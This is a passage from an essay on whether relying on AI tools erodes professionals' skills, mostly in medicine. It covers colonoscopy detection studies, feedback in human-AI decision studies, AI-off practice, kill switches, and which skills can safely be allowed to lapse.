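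Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI mainly makes people less attentive while they have it, the effect could fade once they stop using it.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so colonoscopies with and without AI took place side by side, as in Poland. Adenoma detection without AI didn't decline. But the study covered only one centre, and endoscopists can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons.

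Neither follow-up has reproduced the fall seen in the Polish study, though neither repeated its design exactly. The effect of using such software for a whole career is unknown.

### Forgetting, and never learning

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), published in *Nature* in June 2026, collects evidence from other kinds of work. It reports a survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing their skills through relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't show how many of them have lost skills, and people may be poor judges of this, since those who always use a tool seldom find out how they would do without it.

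The clearest case of forgetting in Lenharo's article comes from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system, which involved no AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they couldn't remember how to do several routine tasks.

Lenharo also describes a randomised trial of learning, run by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task with instructions and web access, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Those with the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code.

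Missing out on that skill is a problem because an engineer who lets AI write her code needs it to check the result. The trial covered one short task, so it can't show what the engineers would have learned over a year. Still, finishing a task with AI seems to be poor evidence that someone has learned to do it. Kevin Crowston, who studies how programmers learn, told Lenharo that people who complete tasks this way are "borrowing skills from the AI".

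### How a tool can teach

A tool can also help people learn. Outcome feedback, which tells people whether each decision was right, seems to matter most. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* examined how the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues treated learning. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any outcome feedback.

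When people got the AI's explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback lets users learn how often the AI's explanations are good reasons to accept its answers.

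This rests on only 24 results with both feedback and explanations. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Synergy also doesn't measure a person's own skill. A radiologist could learn when to defer to her tool and get better results with it every year while her own reading got worse. Someone would have to test her without the tool to find out.

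Nor does feedback always work. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors saw every patient's outcome and still believed the AI's meaningless labels.

Real medical feedback is slower and incomplete. An endoscopist learns from the laboratory whether a polyp she removed was an adenoma, but nobody tells her about the polyps she missed. Detection software could supply some of this missing feedback if it let her **compare her own answer with the tool's**. If the software marks a polyp immediately, she never learns whether she would have seen it herself. This may be one reason the Norwegian trainees kept no clear gain after they lost the software. If the software instead gave no alerts during some examinations and checked the recording before she finished, she could learn what she had missed and go back for it.

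The tool can be wrong, so old cases with known outcomes make better lessons. A trainee could read a mammogram from five years ago, write down her answer, look at the software's score and then learn whether the woman had cancer. After a few hundred cases, she would know something about her own mistakes and the software's, and about whether she or the software tends to be right when they disagree.

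Clinicians may also learn from a tool during ordinary work, as some at Penda Health may have done when they began to trigger fewer of AI Consult's red alerts.

### Practising without the tool

The most common proposal is to have people work without the tool from time to time. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled "AI-off practice" with patients or in simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest AI-off sessions, formal tests of competence and teaching on serrated polyps for trainees.

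The Polish study gives reason to doubt that switching the software off is enough. In the second period, its endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, that unaided work didn't prevent it. An endoscopist who doesn't look carefully on days without AI gets little practice, and she might look harder if someone regularly showed her how many adenomas she finds on those days.

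Endoscopists who work without AI can also miss adenomas that it would have helped them find. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased adenoma detection whatever the endoscopist's skill. Suppose that AI finds an adenoma in 3 more patients out of every 100. A clinic that did one colonoscopy in ten without it would miss adenomas in about 3 more patients per 1,000 than if it always used AI. Practicing on recorded cases avoids this harm, but it doesn't exercise the skill of steering the camera.

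Measuring one person's unaided skill takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies by the same endoscopist before the software arrived and another 800 afterwards. The endoscopist might change jobs before the hospital had enough data. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling results from all its endoscopists, or by testing each of them on recordings in which it already knows where the polyps are.

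*The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, puts every AI tool through a set of checks before trainees can use it. Health systems also increasingly design a tool's "kill switch" before they launch it, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). A switch makes it easy to stop a faulty tool, but somebody still has to do the work, so a good plan would name the people who take over and make sure they have practised recently.

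None of these measures has good evidence behind it yet. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Which skills can people safely give up?

Van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every lost skill as damage and prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist will get less practice at spotting them but can focus more on getting every part of the bowel on camera and deciding what to do about each polyp. They think this shift becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is missing, faulty or misleading.

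When younger surgeons began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, worried that they wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said at a *Newsweek* conference, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without open surgery (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

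The example shows that a skill can stop mattering, but this took 15 to 20 years, and during that time a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who could do the older operation. The example also covers "many" complications, not all of them. A hospital that had stopped teaching open surgery at the start, because it correctly predicted that technology would improve, would have harmed some patients in the meantime.

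Whether people can let a skill lapse depends on whether someone must take over when the tool fails, and how quickly. If a calculator breaks, an accountant can pick up another one, so she doesn't need to be fast at long division. If the retina program IDx-DR can't grade a photograph, the nurse refers the patient to an eye specialist, so only the specialist needs to know how to read retinas. If a surgical robot stops in the middle of an operation, the surgeon can't refer the patient anywhere, so someone in the room has to be able to take over.

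People notice these failures. When a tool fails without any sign, nobody knows to take over, so the user needs her skill in every case. An endoscopist whose clinic relies on her to find the polyps that the software doesn't mark needs to keep her skill at spotting them, even if the software never breaks down.

A clinic could accept the software's result without relying on her. Then she could safely lose the skill, but somebody would still have to find out how often the software is wrong. IDx-DR's developers could measure its accuracy only because specialists had graded the same patients' eyes. A country that relied on such software might need far fewer people who can read a retina than it has today, but it would have to keep training some.
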